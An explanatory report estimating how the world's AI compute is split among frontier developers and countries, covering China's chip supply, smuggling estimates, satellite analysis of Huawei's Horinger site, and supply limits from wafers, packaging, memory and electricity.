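For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69% were in operation, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, the business that rents computing to outside customers. Some of that half still runs DeepMind's models, because Google Cloud sells Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, to businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

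3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Both percentages are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 20–61% for the cloud half and 40–81% for the internal half. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion of expenses in 2025 in a category made up mostly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, so DeepMind's research was probably on a similar scale. DeepMind also pays less than OpenAI for computing, because it mostly uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

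SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of Google's capacity, which is difficult to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. If half went to the cloud business and 40% to DeepMind's training, only a tenth would remain for Google's consumer chatbot, AI search summaries, advertising and everything else. The two figures may measure different things. Google has not said whether "half" refers to electricity, money or computing power.

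Meta has told investors even less. In early 2025 it said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, which includes recommending posts and advertisements, and the rest to generative AI (systems that produce text or images). This is a poor guide to how Meta uses its chips, because the core business also buys equipment unrelated to AI. Suppose that 70% of capital expenditure went to AI, and that the core business took 51% of the total, including all of the non-AI 30%. Recommendation systems would then get 21% of the total, or only 30% of the AI spending.

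In mid-2025, some analysts thought recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. Meta then began hiring leading researchers at great expense, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them more compute per researcher than anyone else had. Epoch AI estimates the AI division's share at 33% to 81%, with a median of 52%, and calls the estimate "vibe-sy". Better data on chip sales would not narrow the range much.

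### Who uses the rest

If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million, which leaves roughly 10 million for everyone else.

Recommendation systems are the best-documented use of AI chips outside frontier AI. They choose the next video, post or advertisement for each user, and many now use large transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Meta has described training one on thousands of GPUs. It credited AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos.

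Small improvements in these systems can pay for a lot of hardware. Meta's advertising business takes in more than $200 billion a year, so a 1% gain is worth $2 billion, enough to rent about 170,000 H100e for a year at the price used above. A company that moved these chips to an AGI project would give up some of that income.

Epoch AI's median estimates imply that Google and Meta used about 1.6 million H100e for their own work outside their frontier AI divisions, including recommendation systems and Google's search, maps, translation and self-driving cars. Chinese companies owned about 1 million more. Subtracting both leaves more than 7 million H100e, over two-fifths of all AI compute in operation, that Epoch AI does not assign to any particular user.

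According to Epoch AI, the likely users of this remainder include smaller developers that train their own language models, the many companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and developers of systems for images, sound, biology or robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also have laboratories that develop large models. Epoch AI does not know how much compute these laboratories use but thinks it could be a lot, so the list of the five largest developers may be wrong.

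Some of the remainder serves the leading developers indirectly. In 2025, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI received a fifth of the revenue but did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity could have been up to about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on other companies' clouds, so its total already includes them.

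### Research, training and inference

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and the other half for research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, it used more for R&D than for inference. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 0.9 million H100e.

Most of a developer's R&D compute goes to experiments rather than the final training runs of finished models. Epoch AI found this pattern in OpenAI's 2024 spending and at other developers. Running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for more than forty training runs the size of Grok 4's. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model that it never released, on 32,000 H100s, about 4% of the AI compute it owned at the end of 2024.

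Anthropic has published more detailed accounts. The table uses the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which combines figures from the prospectus with the article's own estimates.

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
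| Free access to its Claude models, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The share of Anthropic's compute that served paying customers fell while its revenue grew fourteenfold. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had, and that it runs all its compute as one shared resource. Its managers could therefore have sold more compute, but they chose to keep most of it for R&D.

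The 66% is higher than the share that went to training models because it includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which is technically inference even though the company records it as a research cost. These are also shares of spending, and a dollar may buy more computing on Amazon's chips than on Nvidia's.

Developers can move some chips between inference and training within a day. Albergotti (2025) reported in the Semafor article *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic ran inference on most of Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for it. In the evening, when fewer people were using Claude, Anthropic switched some of the chips to training runs, which it paused the next day. A developer could therefore increase its training compute quickly without buying or renting more chips, but it would have to turn customers away.

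### Do a few laboratories control AI compute?

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Google, Microsoft and Meta together own about half, if Microsoft's holdings are near the 2.7 million H100e estimated above. The five largest developers of frontier models used a smaller share, 38% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take one quarter to go into service.

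That percentage depends on the delay before chips start running. If the delay was two quarters, only 12 million H100e were running, and the five developers' 6.1 million would be 51% of them. But a longer delay would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta, which would reduce the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47%. Adding Microsoft's largest plausible capacity for running OpenAI's models brings the share back to about half. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half is therefore reasonable, but the margin is narrow under the least favourable assumptions.

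A developer renting a chip decides what it does, while the cloud company keeps physical possession and decides whom to supply when the contract ends. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could leave its compute "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". Anthropic also said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were at once its suppliers, investors, customers, distributors and competitors, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Contracts limit when either side can withdraw. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel their five-year equipment leases except in a default. Anthropic or SpaceXAI can end their agreement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027.

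The Broadcom leases also complicate the ownership figures because they cover TPUs, which Epoch AI has so far assigned to Google. As Anthropic leases more equipment directly and moves into dedicated data centres, it will be harder to tell from ownership counts which cloud company could withhold chips.

The leading developers' share may grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. Early evidence for 2026 suggests slower concentration, at least for Anthropic. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, two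 people who know Anthropic's plans expect it to have more than 3.5 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's mix of chips in 2025 provided 865 H100e per megawatt, and it puts newer Nvidia chips at 1,210. At those rates, 3.5 gigawatts would support 3.0 to 4.2 million H100e for Anthropic. Worldwide sales through September 2026 are projected to total 44 million H100e. If that many are running at the end of 2026, Anthropic's share would be 7–10%, compared with about 7% a year earlier.

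## Which countries is it in, and who has authority over it?

Most of the owners and developers described so far are American companies, but their chips are not necessarily in the United States. Researchers have calculated each country's share of the world's AI compute in three ways. The results agree fairly well on the United States but differ by a factor of three on China.

| Method | United States | China | Date | What it counts |
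|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers | about 75% | 15% | May 2025 | Location, for 10–20% of the world total |
| Owners | at least 74% | just over 5% | End of 2025 | Ownership, without smuggled chips |
| Customs and production records | 72% | about 10% | 2022 to June 2026 | The country where chips ended up |

The top row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which lists the large AI machines its researchers could identify. The ownership row uses Epoch AI's figures from the previous section. Its 74% covers the five hyperscalers and xAI, and is a minimum for the American share because the "Other" group includes CoreWeave and many other American owners. The bottom row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises a database of AI chip imports that Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The United States and China together received 82% of the AI compute supplied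 since 2022. If the world total was 33 million H100e in mid-2026, about 24 million went to the United States, 3 million to China and 6 million to all other countries.

The answer to a policy question can depend on how compute is counted. According to ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, proposed in December 2025 to cap China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. In the table, China has 7% as much compute as the United States when counted by owner, 14% by customs records and 20% by known machines. Moolenaar's proposal also takes memory and networking into account, which none of these percentages do.

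### Why the shares differ

A list that covers 10–20% of the total gives reliable country shares only if its compilers find the same fraction of machines in every country. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque. The bank MUFG's newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026), presents the same shares without this warning. It also describes them as the part of the world's advanced AI compute that each country "controls", although the list records only where the machines are.

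Timing probably explains much of the difference between the top and bottom rows. According to Epoch AI's customs-based figures, reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60–63% of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Weighted by the compute sold in each period, these shares average 72%, as expected. China's share was therefore probably higher when the list of supercomputers appeared than it is now. But the American share was 75% on the list and nearer 62% in customs records from that time, so the list probably overstated it by capturing the largest and best-publicised machines.

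Smuggling accounts for most of the gap between the ownership and customs figures. If a Singaporean reseller buys a chip and secretly sends it to Shanghai, the chip stays in the "Other" group in the ownership data. Chinese companies legally owned 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e brings their total to 1.7 million, or 8% of the world's AI compute.

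Customs records can reveal some of this trade. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce this pattern if the senders hid the true destination from Malaysian customs and the buyers declared the goods on arrival. Chips that cross the border undeclared would not appear in either country's records.

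China's share also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. Banyan Hill reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of their computing power. The average AI chip that went to China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

### China's stock, part by part

Chinese companies have four sources of AI compute: foreign chips bought legally, Chinese chips, smuggled chips, and chips that they rent in other countries.

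China's recent legal imports are largely chips that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, such as the H20. The H20's peak 8-bit speed is about 15% of an H100's. The United States began to allow faster chips in December 2025. The iXBT article *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the US government had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips, out of more than 3.4 million that the companies had asked to sell. ByteDance and Tencent each received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000.

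These approvals cover at least 880,000 H100e, nearly as much as all Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. But none of the chips had shipped by 11 May, so counting licences is a poor way to measure China's stock. Mathur notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

China's government has also held chips back. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. If Beijing lets in the whole stockpile, the mainland will gain almost as much compute at once as smugglers brought in through the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling.

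Huawei is the main domestic supplier. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, expects it to make 300,000 to 600,000 of its flagship Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each is worth about 0.76 H100e, so the year's output would be 230,000 to 460,000 H100e. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia this year. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

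These figures make comparisons between Chinese and foreign chips look more reliable than they are. A 910C has about five times the peak 8-bit speed of an H20, but ChinaTalk judges it slightly worse for training. Nvidia has an advantage in memory, chip-to-chip links and software, so a total in H100e may overstate what Huawei's chips can do.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling is one of the most uncertain parts of the total. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. Smugglers must get each chip out of a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China, and Epoch AI looked at both steps. For the first, its researchers added up allegations from 2024 and 2025 about chips leaving the supply chain, then reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated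 claims and raised it to account for cases that nobody reported or caught. For the second, they made a separate estimate from the number of brokers selling smuggled chips in China and the volumes they handle.

The two calculations give substantially overlapping results, which is some reassurance, but they are not fully independent because a few sources describe both the diversion and the resale of the same chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which is within Epoch AI's range if most were H100-class. An earlier CNAS study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), argued from the incentives for smuggling: American chips were faster and easier to program than those Chinese companies could buy legally, and smugglers rarely faced penalties.

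The Malaysian trade gap can explain only a small part of Epoch AI's median estimate. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers worth $12.1 million, or about $400,000 each. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 8,000 servers. If each held eight H100-class chips, a common design, they would contain about 64,000 chips, a tenth of the median. Either smugglers moved most of the chips by other routes or without declaring them, or the median is too high.

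Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, but Nvidia's licence applications give an idea of their ambitions. Nvidia asked to send more than 1.1 million chips to units of ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which is more than all Chinese companies together legally owned at the end of 2025. American officials returned all five applications without action, fearing that such sites would help Chinese companies get round the export limits. The United States has since gone further with a ban on remote access to AI chips. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected the ban to hurt China's AI industry in the short term and to speed up work on Chinese alternatives.

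Foreign customers can also rent computing power in China. According to ServerNews, Huawei and several partners have opened a $150 million cluster for them in the southern city of Shantou. It stands beside a landing station for undersea cables, processes the customers' data and sends the results back. A count by location includes this cluster in China's total, although its users are abroad.

### A total for China

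ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds all four sources to get a total of about 2.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's figures for smuggling imply that about 2 million H100e were inside China at the end of 2025. If both are right, Chinese companies were renting roughly 0.8 million abroad. The difference is only approximate because the two estimates cover different dates and rely on different assumptions about smuggling.

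ChinaTalk also made a separate estimate from demand. It put the chips needed to run all of China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other AI services at 237,000 H100e working without pause. It assumed that inference chips are busy 55% of the time, added 128,000 H100e for training, and then assumed that only 20% of all the chips in the country are at work at any moment:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

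The match with the count from supply adds little confidence, even though ChinaTalk's researchers compared their numbers only after finishing. The 20% comes from conversations, and ChinaTalk gives a range of 10–30%. The calculation gives 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%, so it does not rule out any of the estimates above.

The customs-based estimate for mid-2026 is roughly 3 million H100e, compared with Epoch AI's 2 million for the end of 2025. Six months of Huawei's production would explain only a small part of the difference. Smuggling could explain the rest, since the top of Epoch AI's range would raise its figure to almost 3 million. Most of the evidence is consistent with 2 to 3 million H100e inside China in 2026, not counting chips rented abroad.

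### Horinger: counting chips from above

There is little public information on individual Chinese data centres, but satellite images can reveal some details. Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI estimated its capacity.

1. Find the buildings that hold AI chips. AI chips give off a great deal of heat, so Epoch AI looked for dense cooling equipment. It found this in the western and southern parts of the campus but not in the northern part.
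2. Estimate the power. Researchers counted and measured the cooling units, calculated how much heat they could remove, and inferred that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
3. Allow for empty racks. About 76% of the racks in the area reportedly hold equipment, which lowers the figure to about 216 megawatts.
4. Work out the chips. Epoch AI used Huawei's sales, with a delay for installation, to estimate that the three buildings now in operation hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. These amount to 81,000 H100e.

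Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI checked its power estimate of 286 megawatts against the site's electrical substation, which can deliver 304 megawatts, and its backup generators, which can supply 230. Both figures are close enough to the estimate to make a large error unlikely. The chip estimate is less certain, because satellite images don't show the inside of a building and Huawei's sales figures come from analysts.

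Images taken months apart also show how quickly the site has grown. The table uses the running totals in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Date | Building that starts work | Total H100e | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 | 104,000 | 216 MW |
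| February 2028 (estimate) | Building 6 | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Epoch AI treated signs such as moving fans on the cooling towers, water vapour and cars parked outside as evidence that a building was operating. For Building 2, it used a local government notice that the building had passed a completion step in September, then allowed three more months for Huawei to install servers.

Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt. Nvidia's GB200 provides about 1,210, so Horinger's 170 megawatts could support more than 200,000 H100e of Nvidia's chips. China can supply the electricity for large AI sites, but it gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt as it would with GB200s. Huawei's next generation of chips will not change this quickly. Building 6 should add 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts, or only about 270 H100e per megawatt.

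Epoch AI puts Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It is under 6% of Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for Colossus 2. The gap between the largest sites is a poor guide to the national totals, because Horinger holds only 3–4% of the compute inside China. Other Chinese sites are also growing. Huawei's campus at Wuhu may reach 151,000 H100e by December 2027, and ServerNews cites a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at a site in Inner Mongolia.

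### The rest of the world

About 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. MUFG's chart, which is based on the list of known machines, puts the European Union below 5%. Britain, Germany and Japan were once among the leading countries in supercomputing but have only marginal roles in the same list.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia rank high in some counts. Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, a Croatian article based on Epoch AI's data, reports that the two countries have few clusters but extremely powerful ones. It puts the ten leading countries' total at 79 million H100e, half of it in the United States. This total is more than twice what chip makers had sold by mid-2026, so it must include sites that companies have only announced. The Gulf states' rank therefore depends heavily on whether they finish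 their projects. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Planned sites also distort the figures for China. Mreža groups China with India as countries with many clusters but little total computing power, and suggests older hardware or slow adoption might be the cause. That may be right for India, but missing data are a more likely reason for China, since the Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

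Most countries have hardly any AI chips that the public can rent. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the University of Oxford surveyed the big cloud companies' public regions, which are groups of data centres whose capacity any customer can rent. Just over thirty countries had a region with AI chips, leaving more than 150 with none. Most of the regions belonged to American or Chinese companies. The survey does not cover private machines, so a country without a cloud region may still have a few chips in a university or a bank. Its companies can also rent chips abroad, but its government then has no site to inspect and no local owner to regulate.

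### How much governments own

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of the total performance of the world's AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities therefore fell from about 60% to about 20%.

The true public share is probably lower than 20%. Public laboratories usually announce their supercomputers, while companies often keep theirs secret, so a list of known machines probably overstates the public share. Epoch AI's ownership data support the same conclusion, because the "Other" category, which held a fifth of the world's AI compute, included neoclouds and many private businesses as well as public bodies outside China.

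The line between public and private is less clear in some countries than in others. China Telecom, for example, helped to launch one of Huawei's new clusters in Shanghai. A count by type of owner would include China Telecom among companies, although the Chinese government controls it.

### Three states and one data centre

A government can have power over chips even if it owns none. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between activities on a country's territory and those of companies headquartered there. For example, Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with four positions on its territory and one held by its own companies. They add that neither location nor headquarters by itself gives a government control.

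For a data centre, the supplier of the chips matters as well. Three states may therefore have authority over a single site:

- The host state, where the building stands, can inspect it, cut off its electricity or seize its equipment.
- The owner's home state can give orders to the company and punish its managers if they refuse.
- The chip supplier's state can refuse an export licence or attach conditions to it.

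ByteDance's planned expansion in Malaysia involves all three. Nvidia applied to send 508,000 chips to a ByteDance subsidiary there. The United States, as the supplier's state, blocked the delivery by returning the application. Malaysia has authority over the site and over goods that pass through its airports. In October it seized the 30 servers because officials alleged that the shipment lacked the permit it needed to leave the country, according to Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026). China can put pressure on ByteDance's management in Beijing, but it cannot send inspectors to Malaysia or make Nvidia deliver.

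The supplier's state has the most power over chips before delivery, because installed chips keep working without a new licence. The host state can act at any time, but only against equipment within its borders. If ByteDance rented the chips from a Malaysian cloud company, China would have authority over ByteDance but not over the cloud company that owns them.

The United States often holds all three powers at once. It hosts about 72% of the world's AI compute, and its companies own at least 74%. At least about 46% of the world total must therefore be both located in the United States and owned by American companies, and the real figure is probably much higher. Nearly all of these chips are also American designs.

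At Horinger, China is the host state, the owner's home state and the supplier's state. Foreign governments still have some influence over how fast such sites can grow. ChinaTalk reports that much of Huawei's current production relies on processor parts made by the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and stockpiled before the United States tightened its export rules.

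## How fast is the total growing, and what limits it?

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD depend on TSMC, as Huawei does. They get their most advanced processors from it, and they all buy fast memory from the same three companies. The world's AI compute can grow only as fast as these few suppliers expand.

### The stock and the additions

Published growth rates are easy to misread because some describe the stock, meaning everything sold so far, and others describe additions, meaning what makers sell in one quarter or year. In January 2026 Epoch AI put growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI described this as growth in total available capacity, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the researchers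 fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so the figure measures additions.

In October Epoch AI published a lower figure for growth in quarterly additions, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. Additions had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, and the earlier figure of 3.3 averaged that year with the slower growth that followed.

Growth in the stock has also slowed, after a delay. The table uses Epoch AI's quarterly estimates and, for June 2026, the 2.6-fold rise that Li found.

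| Twelve months to | H100e sold in those months | Total sold by the end | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.9 million | 4.3-fold |
| June 2025 | 9 million | 12.6 million | 3.5-fold |
| December 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 2.9-fold |
| June 2026 | 20 million | 33 million | 2.6-fold |

When additions grow at a steady rate for several years, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. If growth in additions slows, the stock keeps growing faster than additions for a while, because it was small compared with the new deliveries. By mid-2026 the two growth rates were nearly equal.

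Some of the early growth may only reflect wider coverage. In the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's dataset, sales by Amazon, AMD and Huawei appear only from 2024, and they made up a quarter of the compute sold in the first three months of that year. Unless the trend line corrects for this, 3.3 is somewhat too high.

It is unclear whether growth in additions is still slowing. In the table, makers sold about 2.3 times as much computing power in the year to June 2026 as in the year before, slightly below the trend of 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July.

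Growth this fast keeps the stock very young. If it multiplies by *g* in a year, the chips that were there at the start make up 1/*g* of the total at the end, so

share sold within the past year = 1 − 1/*g*

If the stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of it is less than a year old at the year's end. The stock actually grew 2.6-fold in the year to June 2026, which made the share 62%. A company that owned none of the world's AI compute in mid-2025 but bought a tenth of the next year's output would have had 6% of the total by mid-2026. If an established owner had stopped buying in mid-2025, its share would have fallen by more than half over the same year.

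The stock would keep growing for a long time even if chip makers stopped expanding production. If the growth trend held, they sold nearly 8 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026. Four more quarters at that level would add 31 million and almost double the total.

### Chip fabrication

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many processors at once. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that factories made 3.2 to 3.5 million of these wafers in the twelve months when wafer production for 2025's AI chips took place. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12%. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment.

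This meant fabrication limited AI chip production only loosely in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, without waiting for a new factory. A designer with very profitable products can usually pay more for a wafer than a phone maker.

But that reserve won't last long at present growth rates. If AI chips needed 2.5 times as many wafers each year as the year before and total output stayed the same, their share would rise from 12% to 30% in one year and 75% in two. The real increase is slower because each generation gets more computing out of a wafer and because TSMC is expanding. Nvidia's Rubin chips will use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where AI designers will need a larger share of capacity. Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

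There are signs that this has begun. Apollo's *The Growing Compute Shortage* (June 2026) described TSMC's capacity as effectively sold out. Apollo is an investment company with an interest in the AI boom, and its note does not separate TSMC's wafer capacity from its packaging capacity. A new leading-edge factory generally takes two to three years to build and equip, so TSMC's output in 2027 and much of 2028 depends mostly on factories it has already started.

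### Advanced packaging

TSMC next mounts the finished processor beside its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process it calls CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the two parts, so a processor can't become a leading AI chip unless there is CoWoS capacity to package it.

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI relies on industry estimates for the end of each year:

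- 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month in 2023
- 35,000 to 40,000 in 2024
- 65,000 to 75,000 in 2025

At the midpoints of the ranges, TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. TSMC can therefore roughly double this capacity in a year, much faster than anyone can build a wafer factory.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. The shortage then eased, although Epoch AI estimates that the four still take 80–85% of the supply. AI designers therefore cannot get much more packaging by outbidding other customers. There is less evidence that packaging is the tightest limit in 2026, because another component was in shorter supply by then.

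### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Micron valued the whole market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

As chip packaging became less scarce during 2025, memory became the bottleneck. Newer chips need far more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. According to Epoch AI, the four American designers' spending on memory rose from 52% of their chip component spending at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Their total spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion in the same two years, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

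Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American export controls closed off that market. The controls temporarily left more memory for the four American designers, but by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly the entire world supply.

Memory is the component with the clearest evidence of a shortage in 2026. In May, Epoch AI reported that all three manufacturers were effectively sold out and that the industry expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and for the machines that print its chips. In June, Apollo reported that memory prices were surging. The expected length of the shortage also shows that expansion is slow. If manufacturers could add enough capacity in six months, the industry would not expect the shortage to last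 through 2027.

Memory companies have reason to be careful about building factories. Naik's notes for MIRI described the semiconductor industry as heavily cyclical, with one or two good years usually followed by one or two bad ones. A company that builds enough capacity for a boom may have to sell its chips during a glut. Customers who pay for the production lines take on part of this risk.

### Servers

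Other companies combine the packaged chips with ordinary processors, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling to build servers. No good public count of AI servers exists, but American customs data give an idea of the volume. Understanding AI (2026) reports that the United States recently imported large computers at an annual rate of more than $500 billion, up from $200 billion a year earlier. Imports of computer parts, such as hard drives and power supplies, more than doubled.

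The category includes computers unrelated to AI, and higher memory prices account for some of the increase. Even so, server assemblers seem to have expanded about as fast as chip sales. Any shortage at this stage is more likely to involve a particular part than assembly as a whole. Epoch AI's component data do not cover networking or the other equipment in a rack, so outsiders would find it harder to see a bottleneck there.

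### Grid connections and electricity

The chips that Epoch AI had counted by January 2026, equivalent to about 15 million H100s, would draw more than 10 gigawatts at their rated power, not including servers and cooling. By July, Epoch AI estimated that AI compute was consuming tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state.

The chip efficiencies given earlier allow a rough estimate of how much power the latest additions need. The 20 million H100e sold in the year to June 2026 require about 17 gigawatts at the rate for Nvidia's GB200 (1,210 H100e per megawatt), or 24 gigawatts at the rate for Anthropic's chips in 2025 (865 per megawatt). If sales grow 2.5-fold again and efficiency doesn't improve, the next year's chips will need 42 to 59 gigawatts.

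A utility may need several years to add power lines and substations for a large customer, and longer if it also needs new power plants. Data-centre operators can shorten the wait by generating electricity on site or building where the grid has spare capacity. The largest AI sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity?* collects statements from executives about these limits. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, because it lacked buildings with power and cooling. In February 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named power, land and supply chains as constraints. Both were explaining why their companies couldn't serve all their customers, so they had some reason to stress causes outside their control.

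A shortage of electricity would leave finished chips in warehouses. Too little memory would mean too few chips for buildings that already have power. Both shortages can happen at once in different places, but the memory makers are sold out everywhere, whereas an operator who can't get power in Virginia may find it in Texas. This suggests that electricity limits individual companies and regions more than it limits the world total in 2026. Local politics may tighten that limit. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many candidates campaigned against data centres, according to Understanding AI.

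### Money

The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2024. Over the first nine months of 2026, their capital expenditure equalled 2.3% of American GDP, up from 1.33% in 2025, though some of it was abroad. Understanding AI finds no American investment boom of similar size since the railroad boom after the Civil War.

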